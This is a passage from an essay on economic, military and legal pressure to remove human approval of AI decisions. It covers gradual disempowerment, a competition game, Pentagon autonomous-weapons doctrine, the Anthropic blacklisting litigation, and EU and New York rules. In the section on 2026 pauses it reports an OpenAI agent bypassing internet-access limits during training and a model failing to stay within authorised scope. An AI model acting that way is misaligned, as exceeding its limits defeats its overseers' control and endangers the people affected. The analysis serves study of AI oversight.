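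So even if Hendrycks is right, machines that are selfish in his sense need not have ends of their own. His prediction is also less certain than his point about approval. Buyers will reject an agent they catch cheating them, so selection favours harmful conduct mainly when buyers can't see it or when other people suffer from it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if machines aren't selfish. It says that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those institutions depend on human work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. If machines did most of the work, states might get their revenue from taxing AI companies and have less reason to listen to citizens, while workers would lose the ability to strike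 and much of their spending power.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall well behind those that hand decisions to AI. They also give two reasons why the pressure to hand over decisions could grow. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people but have few such duties when they use AI, which makes AI artificially cheap. And once people expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it. A trainee who never learns to assess claims can't later check a machine's assessments, so a firm may lose the ability to restore human approval before it realises it wants to.

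*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who lose their jobs can still vote for years, and governments might respond by restricting AI. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this reply, and think companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence the governments expected to restrain them. This is plausible in some countries, but it is a political prediction that doesn't follow from the economics.

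### When competition punishes the careless

Burck had implied the opposite in *Fortune* in 1964, claiming that smarter competitors would beat a company that left its judgement to a machine. If he was right, a firm in the two-firm game that removes approval while its rival keeps it earns less than 3. There is then no dilemma, and competition gives firms a reason to keep human judgement.

This was a sensible view of the computers of the time. The psychologist Ulric Neisser pointed out in the same article that people expect a human decision maker to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, but a computer could handle only situations its programmer had anticipated. A company that let such a machine run its business would soon have made obvious and expensive mistakes.

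The growth figures from the Price equation can show when Burck is right. Suppose again that firms without approval grow by 10% a year and firms with it by 5%, but that each firm without approval also has some chance each year of an accident that destroys it. If the chance is 10%, firms without approval shrink as a group by 1% a year (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99), and firms with approval take over the market. If the chance is 1%, firms without approval still grow by about 9% a year as a group and take over instead. The two groups grow at the same rate when the chance is about 4.5%.

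Burck's claim therefore holds when mistakes are frequent, are discovered quickly and harm the firm that made them, as with Knight Capital's trading fault. Hendrycks's claim holds when mistakes are rare, slow to appear or harmful mainly to others, because losses a firm never bears don't slow its growth. As machines become more reliable, work tends to move from Burck's conditions to Hendrycks's, even if the worst mistakes remain just as damaging.

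Both claims can also be true of the same firm. An insurer could lose to a rival if it let a machine set its whole strategy, or if it made a person approve every claim for a broken window. McKinsey's survey fits this, since it linked the largest gains to knowing when a person should check the output.

### Autonomous weapons

For an army, waiting for human approval may have worse consequences than losing customers. Since about 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically because a sailor might not react in time. Johnson and Kobler worried in 1962 that military computers would act so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. Rival armies also have no common regulator to charge them for removing human approval. A treaty could set limits, but these would be harder to verify than limits on missile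 numbers, because inspectors can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires a person's approval.

Armies have their own reason to keep human approval, since a weapon may attack the wrong side. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A later Pentagon review criticised how crews had operated the largely automatic system. Burck's argument applies here because a force that hands decisions to an unreliable weapon suffers directly.

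The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

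In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. According to the document, a human currently initiates each action. It envisages a move to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, which in Feng and colleagues' terms changes the person's role from operator to observer. The document says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is the same reasoning as in the two-firm game, with an enemy in place of the rival firm.

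They also warn that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and they call for clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported further preparations. The Pentagon memo came two months after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed the new command.

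There is much less public evidence of actual use than of plans. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which its users had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Outsiders can't easily check that statement. "In the loop" could also describe a tired officer approving one target after another, and the tests of Claude Code's reviewers suggest that such approval may catch little.

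### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's best-documented use of a language model led to a lawsuit. According to Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and in September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

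Anthropic argued that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon replied that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Anthropic's objection is therefore partly about the quality of current models, so better models could weaken it.

On 27 February 2026, after talks had failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. The order put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with other military suppliers.

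Even so, the military did not stop using Claude immediately. In late March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quoted a Washington Post report that the model was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. This shows how hard it can be to give up a machine once people depend on it, which was Butler's test. It doesn't show that Claude decided whom to attack, since supporting a campaign could mean summarising intelligence or suggesting targets.

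The Pentagon had applied the label under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, largely for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | The label was retaliation for public criticism | The restrictions could make military systems fail when needed |

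In California, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless". The appeals court in Washington upheld it, which let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, as Reuters reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical system would "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

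On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November. Two days later, the court had not decided. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

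The Pentagon holds a form of the instrumental view. It wants a machine that follows its commander's orders and contains none of its maker's opinions. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the September ruling because under it "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". But an obedient machine can still have wide discretion if a commander orders it to choose targets. A customer's insistence that a computer is only a tool can therefore lead it to remove a restriction that would have kept a person in control.

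The dispute also shows that a powerful buyer can penalise firms for restraint. In the original game, a firm gains 1 by removing approval. If the buyer imposes a penalty of 2 on any firm that keeps it, the gain rises to 3. The government says it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on safety. Whichever account is right, other suppliers can see the consequences of Anthropic's refusal.

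### Promises and pauses in 2026

Three days before Trump's order, a new version of Anthropic's safety policy took effect. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing development is different from keeping an approval step, but the incentives are similar, because a developer that pauses alone may get the payoff of 1 in the first table while its rival gets the 4.

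The new policy makes sense for one company but works badly if everyone copies it. If several developers are about equally strong, none has a significant lead, so none would pause, even if they all thought their safeguards were inadequate.

OpenAI nevertheless paused several times that year. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent got past limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them that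 involved tools.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

If the payoffs in the first table were correct and complete, no developer would do any of this. OpenAI probably faced different payoffs. An agent that attacks another company exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so competition and liability may have punished carelessness, as Burck expected. The training pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than they look, because they followed incidents and the August pause was short. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a product because of its own test results. But a company that shelves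 one model can keep selling the previous one, and may release the new one after fixing the fault.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for developers to slow down together. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment.

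In the repeated game, evaluators inside each company would help because they could report a breach in weeks instead of years. They would help less with other developers, who have promised nothing and might gain if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down. Coordinating the pace is also legally awkward, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit output, and a safety agreement might need the government's permission. Still, the call is evidence that developers can see the dilemma, because two leading competitors said openly that they wanted a slower race. The game predicts that they would prefer this if each could rely on the other.

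### Laws that raise the cost

Since 2018 European data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person consents. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. The ruling made it harder for a company to satisfy the law by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the machine suggests.

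The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Breaking these rules can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, that could easily exceed what it saves by dropping oversight. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

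Liability may restrain developers sooner. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People who suffer injury or property damage from a defective AI system can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. This comes close to the charge of 2 in the game, although the victim must still show that the system was defective and caused the damage. The directive also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a developer can't escape it by moving abroad.

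New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't require human approval, but the reports could help regulators, insurers and rivals notice when a developer has become careless. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but a company with billions of dollars in revenue might gain far more than that by releasing a model a month early.
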